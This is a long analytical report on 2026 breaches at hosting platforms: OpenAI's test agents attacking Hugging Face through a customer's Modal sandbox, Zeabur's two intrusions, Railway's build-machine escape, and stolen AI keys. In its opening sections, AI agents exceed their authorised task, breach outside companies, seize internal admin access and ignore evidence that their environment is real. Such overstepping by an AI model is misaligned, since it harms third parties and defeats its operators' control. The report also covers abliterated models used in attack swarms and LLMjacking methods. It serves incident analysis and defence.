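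Luck also limited the damage. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and contacted Modal to get them removed from the customer's container.

### How long it took to identify the attacker

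Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself but could not tell whose agents were responsible. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the work, because the logs were full of attack code and the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement.

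OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own part only on July 20, after it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to the attack. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

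A criminal would have had no reason to come forward, and Hugging Face might then have known only that the attack came from a container on Modal.

### Did the application have a vulnerability?

Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, said both that the endpoint "allowed anyone on the internet to use their sandboxes for code execution" and that the customer's "code had a vulnerability that was exploited", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*. Modal's written statement describes an application designed to run anyone's code and mentions no vulnerability. OpenAI says its model "exploited" the application, even though the endpoint required no authentication. Hugging Face calls it a public sandbox for evaluating code, which the agents abused and used as a launchpad.

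These descriptions could all be true if the application was meant to run strangers' code under restrictions, for example by compiling a program, testing it and returning only the result. An agent that gained full control of the container would then have gone beyond what the customer intended, and whatever let it do so would be a vulnerability. But if submitted code always ran with full control, the agent used the application as built, for a purpose its owner would have refused. OpenAI describes the result of the takeover but does not identify a mistake in the code. Modal's written statement fits the second possibility better, so the problem was more likely an unsafe setting than a mistake in the code.

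*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a third version. It summarizes a talk that OpenAI gave in August and describes the application as having "a weak API key". If that were right, the customer had tried to restrict access but had done so inadequately. In its later full report, OpenAI agrees with Modal that there was no authentication, so the weak key is probably a mistake or refers to something else.

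If the code had a flaw, most of the blame for the takeover would fall on whoever wrote it. That might be the customer or, if the flaw came with the benchmark's software, the benchmark's maintainers. Modal could hardly have known about the flaw. The customer might have found it with the kind of $4 check described earlier, and could then have fixed it.

If the application was open by design, the customer needed to require a login or limit what the container could do, because there was nothing to patch. Modal can also notice an open endpoint more easily than a flaw in a customer's code, because a platform can see which endpoints accept requests without a login but cannot review every line its customers write. Calling the problem a vulnerability therefore makes Modal look less responsible than calling it an unsafe setting.

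Modal replies that exposing a sandbox to unauthenticated traffic is "never the default", so the customer must have chosen to do it. For incoming traffic, this is a good answer to the complaint that platforms steer customers into unsafe choices. It doesn't address outgoing traffic, which Modal allows by default and which carried the attack to Hugging Face. Modal now recommends limiting outbound access on anything exposed to the internet, but leaves that to the customer. Modal also doesn't mention having noticed the agents in the four days before Hugging Face contacted it.

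Neither reading helps OpenAI much. A customer who runs an endpoint that accepts anyone's code arguably invites strangers to submit some, but not to take over the container and attack a third company from it. Hugging Face had issued no such invitation. Many of the agents recognized that they were exceeding their task, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

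OpenAI also had more warning than anyone else. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, a day before agents reached the internet again. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

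### Would a login have prevented the attack?

A login on the customer's endpoint would have made the attack harder but probably not prevented it. The agents had internet access before they found the application, and they combined other public services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages, to send requests and read the replies. On July 12 an agent used the container on Modal to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from Hugging Face. That evening another agent obtained the same file through a system inside OpenAI. The container probably mattered more for the attack on Hugging Face's internal network, because the agents needed a machine they could connect to the VPN.

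This weakens any claim that the customer or Modal caused the whole loss. Fixing the dataset software would have done more to prevent it, because both ways into the workers depended on that software. The agents might still have found another way in, since hundreds of them had days to look.

Several accounts cover these points, but they are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises with records that OpenAI supplied, and did not study the takeover of the application on Modal in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI repeats Modal's claim that its platform was not compromised, as do Wijk and colleagues. Nobody has disputed the claim, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues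 report having examined Modal's systems.

### Leaked credentials and an unnamed storage service

The agents also used an account on a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", which stores software packages and similar files for its users. One user's credential had leaked, and according to Willison's notes, the agents found it in a public archive of leaked text posts. From July 9 to 13 they used the account to store stolen credentials, replies from other services and files for further attacks, including attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond the misuse of that account.

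The agents would have looked to the service like the user whose credential they held. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with whoever leaked the credential, though a platform can search public sources for its users' keys and cancel any it finds. OpenAI told Axios in July that the incident involved four accounts on four services.

OpenAI's report does not identify the service. The Swarm traces investigation found that agents uploaded container images to Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made containers. OpenAI describes agents publishing container images at Organization 1 too, but this similarity does not prove that Organization 1 is Docker Hub.

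The customer on Modal is also unnamed in both OpenAI's report and Modal's statement. In July a source told Axios that the application was connected with CyberGym, and Modal declined to comment. OpenAI later confirmed the connection in its report. This identifies the software but not who deployed it, because CyberGym is a public research tool that people other than its creators could have set up on Modal.

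### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other AI developers have since disclosed that their models entered outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents between July 30 and September 9, which it reviews in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of their test environment to reach real targets.

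Anthropic still judged its models' behaviour to be misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. That incident is the closest to the Modal case, because the model used a service that hosts other people's code and could have harmed anyone who installed the package.

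CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports one case at Meta. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports three affected companies. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models during tests. In all of these incidents, the AI developer was also the operator, so the victims could at least identify a company that could pay for the damage.

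## From one customer's application to the whole platform: Zeabur, 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents used a customer's container on Modal to attack other companies, but apparently never got into Modal's own systems. On August 27, 2026, an attacker did get into the systems of Zeabur, a smaller platform that hosts websites, databases and automation tools. The attacker entered through one customer's chat application and within hours was reading other customers' keys. A second break-in followed in October, and Zeabur is now closing down.

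The fullest account of the August attack comes from Lin, Zeabur's founder, who identifies four boundaries that the attacker crossed.

### The four boundaries

The attack began with NextChat, the ready-made chat interface. The customer was running version 2.16.1, which had a known flaw (CVE-2026-7644) in the feature that connects a language model to outside tools. NextChat did not properly check whether a request was authorized, so a stranger could run code in the customer's container. A patched version would have prevented this, but Lin does not say when the flaw became public or whether a patch was available. Requiring a separate login for the whole application would probably have prevented it too.

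A platform can't rely on its customers to maintain this boundary. Suppose a cluster runs 500 applications and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one application is vulnerable is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. The numbers are invented, but any platform with many customers should assume that an attacker will get into at least one customer's workload.

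From the container, the attacker reached a routing cache, which Zeabur used to look up which application should receive the traffic for each web address. The customer's application ran on a shared cluster in Tokyo, where Zeabur allowed internal network connections between different projects and its access controls did not block connections to the cache. The cache also held Legacy API Keys, an old type of key that let people and scripts give instructions to Zeabur's control plane. Lin describes no escape from the container to the host machine, so the container's isolation may have worked as designed. Blocking customers' workloads from the cache or storing the keys elsewhere would have stopped the attacker here.

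The attacker tested the keys in bulk and found one that belonged to a team administrator. Legacy keys had no expiry date and no limits on how they could be used. This one gave access to Zeabur's internal projects, including the environment variables of a management service, which contained a root key for Zeabur's AWS account. Zeabur, itself an AWS customer, had left a powerful, long-lived key in an environment variable, as many of its own customers probably do. An administrator's key limited to particular tasks could have kept the attacker away from those variables. An AWS key with only the permissions the management service needed would have made the variables much less useful to the attacker.

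Zeabur sensibly ran its core systems at a different cloud provider and gave the production database no public address. But a scheduled maintenance job on the Tokyo cluster had a private connection to the database, which it needed to clean up services on the cluster. The attacker used the root key to take control of the cluster, and so gained the job's connection and database credential. That credential could read far more than the job required, including customers' environment variables, which a narrower credential would have protected. Zeabur could also have had its core systems send the cluster a list of services to remove, so that the cluster needed no connection to the database. Zeabur cut the connection after the attack.

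Any one of these fixes would have blocked this path, but the earlier ones would have prevented more harm. An attacker stopped at the Tokyo cluster would still have controlled it, and presumably everything customers were running there. Without the keys in the cache, the attacker could have tried to connect to neighbouring workloads but would have had no obvious way into the control plane.

Zeabur was already retiring both the shared clusters and the Legacy API Keys. It announced the end of the shared clusters in February 2026, then stopped accepting new projects on them in March and new services in April. The NextChat application predated these limits and was still running in August. The limits did not protect the customers who remained, and Lin accepts that Zeabur should have maintained isolation on the clusters until the last workload was gone.

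### Timing and detection

| Time (UTC) | Time since the first confirmed request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 27, 02:34 | 0 | Somebody starts probing Zeabur's platform |
| 02:36 | 2 minutes | The attacker uses the administrator's key |
| 03:54 | 1 hour 20 minutes | The attacker reads project environment variables with that key |
| 05:46 | 3 hours 12 minutes | The attacker logs in to AWS as the root user |
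| 07:26 | 4 hours 52 minutes | A service account on the Tokyo cluster gains full administrator rights |
| 07:54 | 5 hours 20 minutes | First confirmed intrusion in the production database |
| 11:52 | 9 hours 18 minutes | Bulk reading of customers' variables begins |
| August 28, 02:34 | 24 hours | Zeabur receives its first report of a misused API key |

The attack probably started before 02:34. The administrator's key came from the cache, and the attacker was using it two minutes after the first confirmed request, so the break-in at NextChat had almost certainly happened already. Lin does not say when the break-in occurred.

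Zeabur's monitoring missed all of this. An alert on the root login would have given the company about six hours to act before the bulk reading began, and one on the first database access would have given it four. That is little time for a small company to investigate an attack, but enough to disable a key.

Lin does not say whether the attacker was an AI agent. *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, connects the breach to AI only through the theft of keys for AI services. The timeline doesn't settle the question either, because a person with a few scripts could have produced it. The attacker tried one AWS key 47 seconds after reading it, which suggests automation, but more than an hour passed between some of the other steps, and nearly four hours passed between the first database access and the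 bulk reading.

The attacker seems to have wanted access to AI models from the start. Less than four minutes after the first confirmed request, they created a key for AI Hub, Zeabur's own AI service. Zeabur found no usage or charges on any of the AI Hub keys the attacker created. The keys that customers had stored in their environment variables were much more useful to the attacker.

### What Zeabur told its customers

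Zeabur posted a public warning at 07:11 on August 28, more than four and a half hours after the first report of abuse. It sent affected users a first notice at 08:53 and a second at 17:03, which was 29 hours after the bulk reading began. Lin concedes that the first notice did not cover everyone or everything affected, because Zeabur had misjudged the scope from incomplete evidence.

Zeabur's public warning, *Unauthorized Access to Project Environment Variable Data* (2026), listed 26 names of exposed variables, including those that usually hold OpenAI keys or database passwords. It also covered variables with other names if their contents looked like a key from one of six providers. Neither list included xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Yet customers reported sudden jumps in their xAI, Anthropic and OpenRouter bills, according to *金鑰放雲端被竊！台灣AI新創Zeabur創辦人公開道歉、承諾賠償*, by the Taiwanese outlet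 三立新聞網. A customer who checked only the published names could have wrongly concluded that a key was safe. Zeabur now recommends that customers replace every credential they ever stored in its environment variables.

On August 30, two days after customers were told to change their keys, Zeabur accidentally disrupted several features while tightening its internal access controls. One of them was the feature for managing environment variables, so some customers may have been unable to enter their new keys.

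Zeabur's explanation of the attack also changed. On August 29 it said the attack had begun with a leaked AWS administrative credential and did not mention any customer's application. It first mentioned NextChat publicly on September 9, when it announced the full report. Early in the investigation, the company also suspected LiteLLM, an open-source program that AI Hub used to pass requests to AI models, but LiteLLM is not part of the final explanation. If the investigation had ended in August, the case would have looked like a simple leak of the platform's own credentials.

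The amount of stolen data remains in dispute. On August 31, 三立新聞網's *Zeabur資安風暴延燒！暗網驚見612GB「完整資料」打包開賣* reported that someone was selling 612 GB of what they called Zeabur's complete data, including source code and cloud keys. Zeabur said its logs did not support the claim. Ray Wang, an AI expert quoted in the report, thought the attacker might have obtained the customer database and that the damage could be worse than Zeabur had admitted. Zeabur's evidence is better than an anonymous seller's advertisement, but Lin acknowledges gaps in the company's cluster, network and database records, so the lack of a log entry does not prove that the data wasn't stolen.

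### Responsibility and compensation

Lin calls the NextChat flaw the entry point but does not blame the customer for the breach. A platform that runs other people's applications, he writes, is "responsible for limiting the networks, data, and permissions an attacker can reach". He lists four things that made the damage worse: platform credentials in the routing cache, keys without limits or expiry dates, excessive cloud permissions, and the maintenance job's connection and database credential. All four were under Zeabur's control. In effect, Lin argues that a provider must plan for security failures by its customers, though a customer could still be at fault for running vulnerable software.

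Zeabur also promised to pay for some of the damage. Customers had to submit a support ticket with usage records from the AI provider or other service, showing when the abuse happened and what it cost. By August 30 Zeabur had verified about 63% of the claims and was still reviewing around 21%. The remaining 16% or so presumably needed more evidence from the customer. The company aimed to arrange payment for verified claims by September 30 but warned that unusually large claims might take longer. On September 9 it said it had verified most of the claims.

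Zeabur's updates do not give the number of claims or the total amount, so it is hard to tell from the percentages how much customers lost. Zeabur also designed the process only for unauthorized charges on stolen keys. It offered no set payment for the hours customers spent replacing credentials, or for business they lost while doing it. Even unauthorized charges could be hard to prove if a customer used the same key for several applications, because the provider's bill might not separate the thief's usage from the customer's. Zeabur also did not say whether it would cover abuse that happened after a customer received a notice and failed to act on it.

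### The October break-in

Zeabur suffered its second attack on October 14 and 15. The published accounts mention no vulnerable customer application this time. 李 (2026) reports in *91APP、Zeabur為何接連遭駭* that the attacker used AWS keys and cluster-management tokens that Zeabur had stored unencrypted in a private configuration repository, and got in through management interfaces open to the internet. 李 does not explain how the attacker obtained the credentials from the repository. The attack lasted more than 16 hours without triggering an alert, and Zeabur began to investigate only after users reported problems.

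The attacker read about 3.22 million environment variables belonging to 321,810 accounts. Heaton (2026) adds in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* that Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. Zeabur missed them when it replaced its credentials after the August attack.

That is hard to reconcile with the September report, in which Lin listed disabling or replacing "every internal administrative key" as completed. Zeabur could only replace the keys it knew about, and it evidently had no complete list. 李 reports that some keys still worked four months after Zeabur had shut down the service they belonged to.

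Two other improvements from September also fell short. Zeabur had added alerts for unusual cloud activity and suspicious database queries, but they did not detect the October attacker. It had also introduced a way to store environment variables on a customer's dedicated server, which no other customer shares, instead of in Zeabur's central database. New services on dedicated servers used it by default, but existing ones had to migrate, and it was not available on shared clusters. The central database therefore still held millions of variables five weeks later.

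Zeabur again underestimated the damage at first. According to *Zeabur宣布將停止營運* (孫, 2026), it told users that the attack had affected only the shared clusters, then found that the attacker had also entered some dedicated servers on Google Cloud. The exposed data included the environment variables, account information, API tokens, and keys for Zeabur's email-sending service.

There is somewhat more reason to suspect an AI agent in the October break-in than in August, but an agent's involvement is not documented. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, include Zeabur in a series of "agentic attacks" on at least nine platforms that month. However, they name Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp, not Zeabur, as the companies that reported signs of an "agent swarm", and they found no single flaw or component that connects the attacks.

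Zeabur found that the October attacker mainly wanted keys that could be used immediately, especially for AI services, and had tried to use stolen AWS keys on Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to AI models. Zeabur had seen the same preference in August. This preference doesn't show whether an AI agent carried out the attacks, because a human thief would want these keys just as much.

### The shutdown

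Lin announced on October 17 that Zeabur would close. Read and McCarthy attribute the closure to the October break-in. According to 孫, Lin gave broader reasons in his letter to users: system security, the burden of maintenance and the investment needed to continue. He also said that AI had increased demand for hosting but made deployment easier, and that Zeabur's growth had begun to stall. The attacks probably hastened a decision that the company might have faced anyway.

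Under the closure plan, Zeabur suspends the shared clusters from December 1, though customers can restart their services to back up data until December 31. Dedicated servers close during December as their current terms expire, so some customers face a deadline before December 31. An exposed key remains unsafe after a move to another host, so customers still have to cancel the old keys with the companies that issued them.

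Customers must apply separately for refunds of their account balances and for compensation for the attacks. Both applications go through Zeabur's support service. When Lin announced the closure, he had not set a date for that service to end. Customers whose claims are still unresolved when support ends may find it much harder to collect, regardless of what Zeabur promised in August.

Taipei's chief consumer protection officer said that Zeabur should normally return unused balances in the currency customers had paid in. But Zeabur is registered in the United States and has no branch in Taiwan, so the officer treated complaints as cross-border disputes and suggested that customers try an international complaints website or their card issuer. A card issuer may be able to reverse a payment to Zeabur for hosting it never provided, but that would not recover what a thief spent on the customer's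 account with an AI provider.

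## Stolen customer keys: Railway and other platforms, autumn 2026

Zeabur was one of many platforms that lost customers' keys in autumn 2026. Read and McCarthy of the security company Wiz had counted twelve by early November, most of them services for developers who build with AI. Railway was among the largest, and its attacker got in without any customer having made a mistake.

### Why attackers want a platform's keys

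Anyone who holds an API key can usually use the account behind it from any computer until the company that issued the key cancels it. A hosting platform holds keys for thousands of accounts, and it must be able to read them because it passes them to each application at startup. Encrypting the keys therefore stops a thief who copies only the database, but not one who also reaches the system that decrypts them.

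The earlier formula for when a target is worth attacking shows how much this matters. Suppose a platform stores the keys of 100,000 customers, and 1,000 of them have a key that a thief could sell for $200. The whole collection is worth $200,000, so an attacker with a 5% chance of stealing it could spend up to $10,000 on the attempt and still expect to break even. To break into those customers one at a time, the attacker would have to find a different flaw in many of them, without knowing beforehand which 1,000 had keys worth selling.

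Keys for AI services are also unusually easy to turn into money. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says thieves can sell stolen access quickly because AI computing power is scarce and expensive. Many accounts have no usage limit by default, and complicated billing makes the theft harder to notice. The security industry calls this kind of theft LLMjacking. Brokers buy and resell the stolen access, so the person who breaks into a platform doesn't need to have any use for a language model.

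Some buyers may want the access for distillation, training one AI model on the answers of another. Cooper and colleagues believe that Railway's attacker meant to sell keys to resellers who supply this market. OpenCode and CommandCode, two other companies in the autumn wave, also blamed distillation. But it is hard to establish the buyers' purpose from a bill. TechRadar reports that the stolen Railway keys were used for coding agents as well as AI training, and people who just want a cheap coding assistant might also buy stolen access.

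### How the attacker got into Railway

Railway has to build an application before running it. A build machine fetches the customer's code, installs the components it needs and packages everything into an image, a file from which the application can start. Like the finished application, the build machine runs third-party code, in this case commands written by the customer or a component's maintainer. It also needs credentials for some of Railway's internal systems, if only to deliver the image. In October, Railway was running several customers' builds on the same virtual machine and relying on isolation to keep them apart.

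The attacker began probing the build machines at 06:50 UTC on October 20. At 07:28 they used a zero-day to partly escape one build's isolation, which let them read some files on the host machine and obtain a credential belonging to the build servers.

Railway had intended the build servers' credential only for finishing builds, and at first the attacker failed to use it anywhere else. But Temporal, the program that scheduled Railway's build tasks, accepted it as proof of a trusted client. The attacker then used Temporal to read the histories of 353 builds, including stored variables, according to *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* (Antipov, 2026). Each build task also contained a GitHub token, but Railway had limited that token to reading a single repository, and it did far less damage than the build servers' credential.

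One of the 353 builds was for Railway's own support site. Railway hosts the site on its own platform and keeps the site's code in the same repository as many of its internal services. The attacker used the build credential to download a copy of that repository. Cooper and colleagues say this source code let the attacker run many agents at once and move quickly between systems.

Railway's monitoring worked better than Zeabur's. An alert about unusual requests to a store of finished builds reached the engineer on call at 13:58, six and a half hours after the attacker escaped the build. Railway halted all builds at 17:03, replaced the stolen credential at 17:28 and fixed the isolation flaw. Railway then believed it had contained the attack and let customers build again. The attacker tried to escape from another build and failed.

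The attacker still had the code, however, and used it to find a second way in. Railway's cloud systems used OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard by which one system confirms the identity of another, and Railway had configured it to accept requests it should have rejected. TechRadar reports that the attacker found this mistake in the copied code and used it to get temporary cloud credentials. From there, Antipov writes, they obtained a login key for a management server, where they found what they needed to decrypt customers' environment variables.

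The attacker sent requests to Railway's key-management service from 04:42 to 07:14 on October 21, mainly targeting AI provider keys. Railway halted builds again eight minutes later and had completely removed the attacker by 09:24.

Railway could not have patched the zero-day before it knew about it. But the other steps depended on two mistakes that it could have found. A scheduler trusted the wrong credential, and a cloud system trusted the wrong requests. After the August attack on Zeabur, Lin argued that a platform must plan for a compromised workload, and the same applies to a compromised build. Railway has since moved each build to its own temporary virtual machine, so an attacker who escapes from a build should no longer find other customers' builds on the same machine.

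### What the attacker could read

Railway estimates that the attacker decrypted variables in at most 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000, which implies that it has more than five million. Railway could tell from its logs where decryption might have succeeded, but not exactly which values the attacker took. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) had already stressed this in October, when Railway published its preliminary findings. Many of the 100,000 workspaces may have contained nothing worth stealing.

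Railway confirmed that the attacker had also compromised linked tokens, including GitHub tokens, belonging to 1,852 users. Railway cancelled the tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them to enter Railway accounts or that the attacker had downloaded customers' source code.

Cooper published the first notice at 20:44 on October 21, about 16 hours after the decryption began. He told every customer, not just those under the ceiling, to replace every stored variable. He also said that Railway had asked AI providers to cancel the keys. That request was probably more useful than the notice, because it didn't depend on 100,000 customers reading their email.

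Railway had meanwhile paused all deployments, so customers could not release new versions of their applications when they most needed to. If they cancelled an old key immediately, they risked breaking an application that still relied on it, but if they waited, the thief still had a working key. Railway had a good reason to keep its build machines off, since the attack had come in through them. It did not finish restoring builds for all its plans until 22:49 on October 22, about 26 hours after the notice and more than 39 hours after the second halt.

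### The bill, and who pays it

The unauthorized AI charges, about $740,000 in total, average $7.40 across 100,000 workspaces, but the losses were probably uneven because a few keys with high limits could account for most of the total.

Railway asked the AI providers to refund the charges and promised to cover whatever they refused. At least one, OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many different AI models, declined to give refunds, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. If Railway keeps its promise, it will pay those customers itself, so the customers' final loss will be less than the $740,000 stolen. The offer is generous because Railway cannot control what a provider charges or how quickly it blocks a stolen key.

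The promise covers AI charges, but the attacker had also requested keys for cloud services, databases and payment systems. Railway found no evidence of access to customers' databases. However, *Railway Breach Linked to $371K in Drained Crypto Wallets* (Stone, 2026) reports that the security researcher Taylor Monahan linked the breach to about $371,000 in cryptocurrency taken from more than 200 addresses on at least 19 blockchains. Monahan counted more than 500 transactions. Railway had not confirmed the link when Stone wrote on October 24. If Monahan is right, the owners are worse off than the victims of AI charges, because no provider can write off their losses.

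A single organization can lose almost as much even if its hosting platform loses no keys. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, lost about $600,000 in tokens (the units AI companies charge for) through a flaw in its own application. The size of the bill shows that a thief needs only one account with a large allowance, and that even an organization with expert knowledge of AI agents can leave one exposed. It doesn't show whether an AI agent found the flaw. Railway's customers could reasonably ask the platform to pay, whereas METR's flaw was on the customer's side of the shared responsibility model.

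### From one test call to 800,000

Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys that gave access to AI models through Amazon Bedrock. Both keys belonged to businesses. Wiz traced their theft to one of the autumn break-ins but did not name the platform.

Someone first tested the keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft, in a one-minute sweep that included keys from several organizations. The test was a single request from a home internet address, which failed for Claude Fable 5.1 and then succeeded with the older Claude Opus 5.5. Most victims would have had no chance to react by then. Any similar test of Railway's keys would have happened long before Cooper's notice.

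For the next few days, a small program made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, using the two about a minute apart, apparently just to check that they still worked. Charges for so few calls would be easy to miss on a company's bill. The addresses the calls came from were a better clue, since both keys had previously been used mostly from the platform's own machines.

Four days after the first test, somebody used one of the keys to send one request to each of a long list of models from different developers, through a changing set of addresses. All of the models worked except Fable. A few hours later a script checked the account's usage limits, and the heavy use began 22 seconds after that. Over the next 30 hours about 800,000 calls used the key, more than seven a second, and roughly 90% succeeded. Three quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models. The owner's settings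 allowed requests to any region of the world, which spread the load enough that Amazon's rate limits slowed only about 6% of the calls. The calls stopped when someone dealt with the key.

The second round of testing would make sense if someone else had acquired the key. A thief who had been checking it for four days already knew that it worked, but a buyer might want to see which models it gave access to. Wiz's data don't prove a sale, and the same person could have done everything.

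None of this required an AI agent, because simple scripts can test a key, keep checking it and send requests in bulk. The product that a buyer was running on somebody else's account may have been an agent.

### Other platforms

Read and McCarthy and Heaton together list thirteen incidents that autumn besides those at Railway and Zeabur. The table below gives ten of them. Some dates are for the attack and others for its disclosure. "None cited" means neither account cites specific evidence of an agent.

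| Service | Date (2026) | Entry point as stated | What was taken or exposed | Evidence of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiDB Cloud (databases) | September 9 to October 7 | Stolen service-account credentials | Internal data, including encrypted customer API keys | None cited |
| Brev (Nvidia) | October 4 to 20 | Not disclosed | Possibly login keys for customers' virtual machines | None cited |
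| Fireworks AI | October 6 | Access to credentials | Attacker sought stored keys | Company reported signs of an "agent swarm" |
| Lightning AI | October 15 | Access to credentials | Attacker sought stored keys | None cited |
| OpenCode Console | October 16 to 17 | A "legacy system" | Possibly AI keys saved by 1.4% of users | Company reported signs of an "agent swarm" |
| OVHcloud command-line tool | October 19 | Attacker replaced the downloads of five releases | Secrets on the computers of people who installed it | None cited |
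| LiteLLM | October 21 | GitHub tokens stolen from three engineers | Keys and passwords on users' machines | None cited |
| Warp | October 23 | A supplier's software | Logs of AI agents and data on usage | Company reported signs of an "agent swarm" |
| CommandCode | October 28 | Not disclosed | Attacker sought stored keys | None cited |
| Northflank | October 30 | Not disclosed | Customers told to assume that all environment variables were exposed | None cited |

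Andromeda, another of the thirteen, called its October 9 incident part of an "industry-wide attack". Trigger.dev and Chainstack reported their incidents around the start of November but had not described the attackers' methods when Wiz last updated its list.

PingCAP, which runs TiDB Cloud, says the copied keys were encrypted. The attacker claims to be able to read more than 42,000 that still work, but PingCAP has not verified that claim. Encryption protected Railway customers' keys only until the attacker gained the means to decrypt them, so TiDB Cloud customers have little reason to wait for the dispute to end before replacing their keys.

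OpenCode Console stores a team's AI key so that members can use it without seeing it. Some users discovered that deleting the key from Console did not cancel it, because only the AI provider could do that. Console's spending limits did not help either, because a thief with a copy of the key could use it without going through Console. One user reported losing $1,700.

Northflank first learned of the threat from Wiz, and within hours customers were reporting that strangers had used their AI keys. Northflank told all customers to replace all their keys. The instruction was broad, but it avoided Zeabur's mistake of publishing a list that was too short.

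In the LiteLLM and OVHcloud cases, the attackers altered software that people install, and it collected the keys from each machine. Unlike in the other cases, they didn't need to break into a store of customers' keys. The altered version of LiteLLM ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. A customer who had installed it in an application on a hosting platform could have had that application's keys stolen without any failure by the platform. The altered files for OVHcloud's tool were available for only 94 minutes, but the attacker had also replaced the published checksums, the codes that let users verify a download. People who installed the tool through Homebrew, a separate distribution service, were safe because Homebrew had kept the original checksum and would have rejected the altered file.

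Heaton concludes that none of these companies suffered a breach because of anything its customers did. That seems right for this group, but it would be wrong for the August attack on Zeabur, which began in a customer's outdated application. Customers also had some influence over their losses, because a stolen key is worth much less to a thief if it has a low spending limit at the AI provider.

### How good is the evidence of agents?

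The evidence from most of the incidents doesn't establish that AI agents carried them out, although Wiz labels the whole series "agentic attacks". Even the three companies that reported a "swarm" may have seen only many fast requests at once, which several people with scripts can also produce.

The evidence at Railway is more specific. Cooper and colleagues describe "a contest of agent speed" against "abliterated" models, which someone has altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. They say the models ran in a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) similar to one called ARTEX, and they credit this identification to Wiz. If this is correct, the attacker used open-weight models, outside any AI developer's control. The strong suspicion that an agent was involved rests on the accounts of the victim and a security company that studied the attack. The evidence is still weaker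 than for the July attack on Hugging Face.

Antipov notes that nobody has proved that one group was responsible for the attacks. The attackers wanted the same things, mostly keys to AI services, but a good market for stolen keys would attract unrelated thieves at the same time.

### A Railway engineer's agents at Primcloud

In November it emerged that a Railway engineer had run AI agents against Primcloud, a rival cloud platform, according to *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026). The engineer admitted testing agents on the platform. Primcloud's founder says that the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network. No data was lost.

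In this case, the person who ran the agents has admitted using them, but how to describe what they did remains open. A legitimate security test might well search for exposed secrets and scan a network, so the founder's account of what the agents did is compatible with the engineer's word for it. Whether it was a legitimate test depends on whether Primcloud had agreed to it. A platform that notices an agent collecting secrets cannot tell a curious competitor from a thief, so it has to treat both as an attack.

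### More attacks, but few new methods

On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold model access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers may therefore be using stolen keys to run some of the attacks that steal more keys.

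The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Railway's zero-day is an exception to that second judgment, at least for the first few minutes of the attack. After that, the attacker relied on a credential with too much access and an incorrect trust setting, and attackers were exploiting mistakes like those long before they had agents.

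## Limiting what a compromised workload can reach

Once an attacker, whether a person or an AI agent, controls a customer's application, the harm depends on the barriers around that workload. Each barrier adds expense or reduces speed or convenience, and none limits every kind of spillover.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls files, memory and network connections. Applications use these by sending the kernel requests called system calls. Isolation technologies differ mainly in which kernel handles those requests.

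An ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, shares the host's kernel with every other container on the machine. The kernel lets each container see only its own files and processes. This adds very little overhead, but an attacker can escape through a flaw in the kernel or a setting that gives the container too much access.

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a substitute kernel between the application and the host. It intercepts every system call and handles most of them itself, which leaves an attacker much less of the host's kernel to attack. Some requests still reach the host. For that reason *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of Kata Containers, which runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine.

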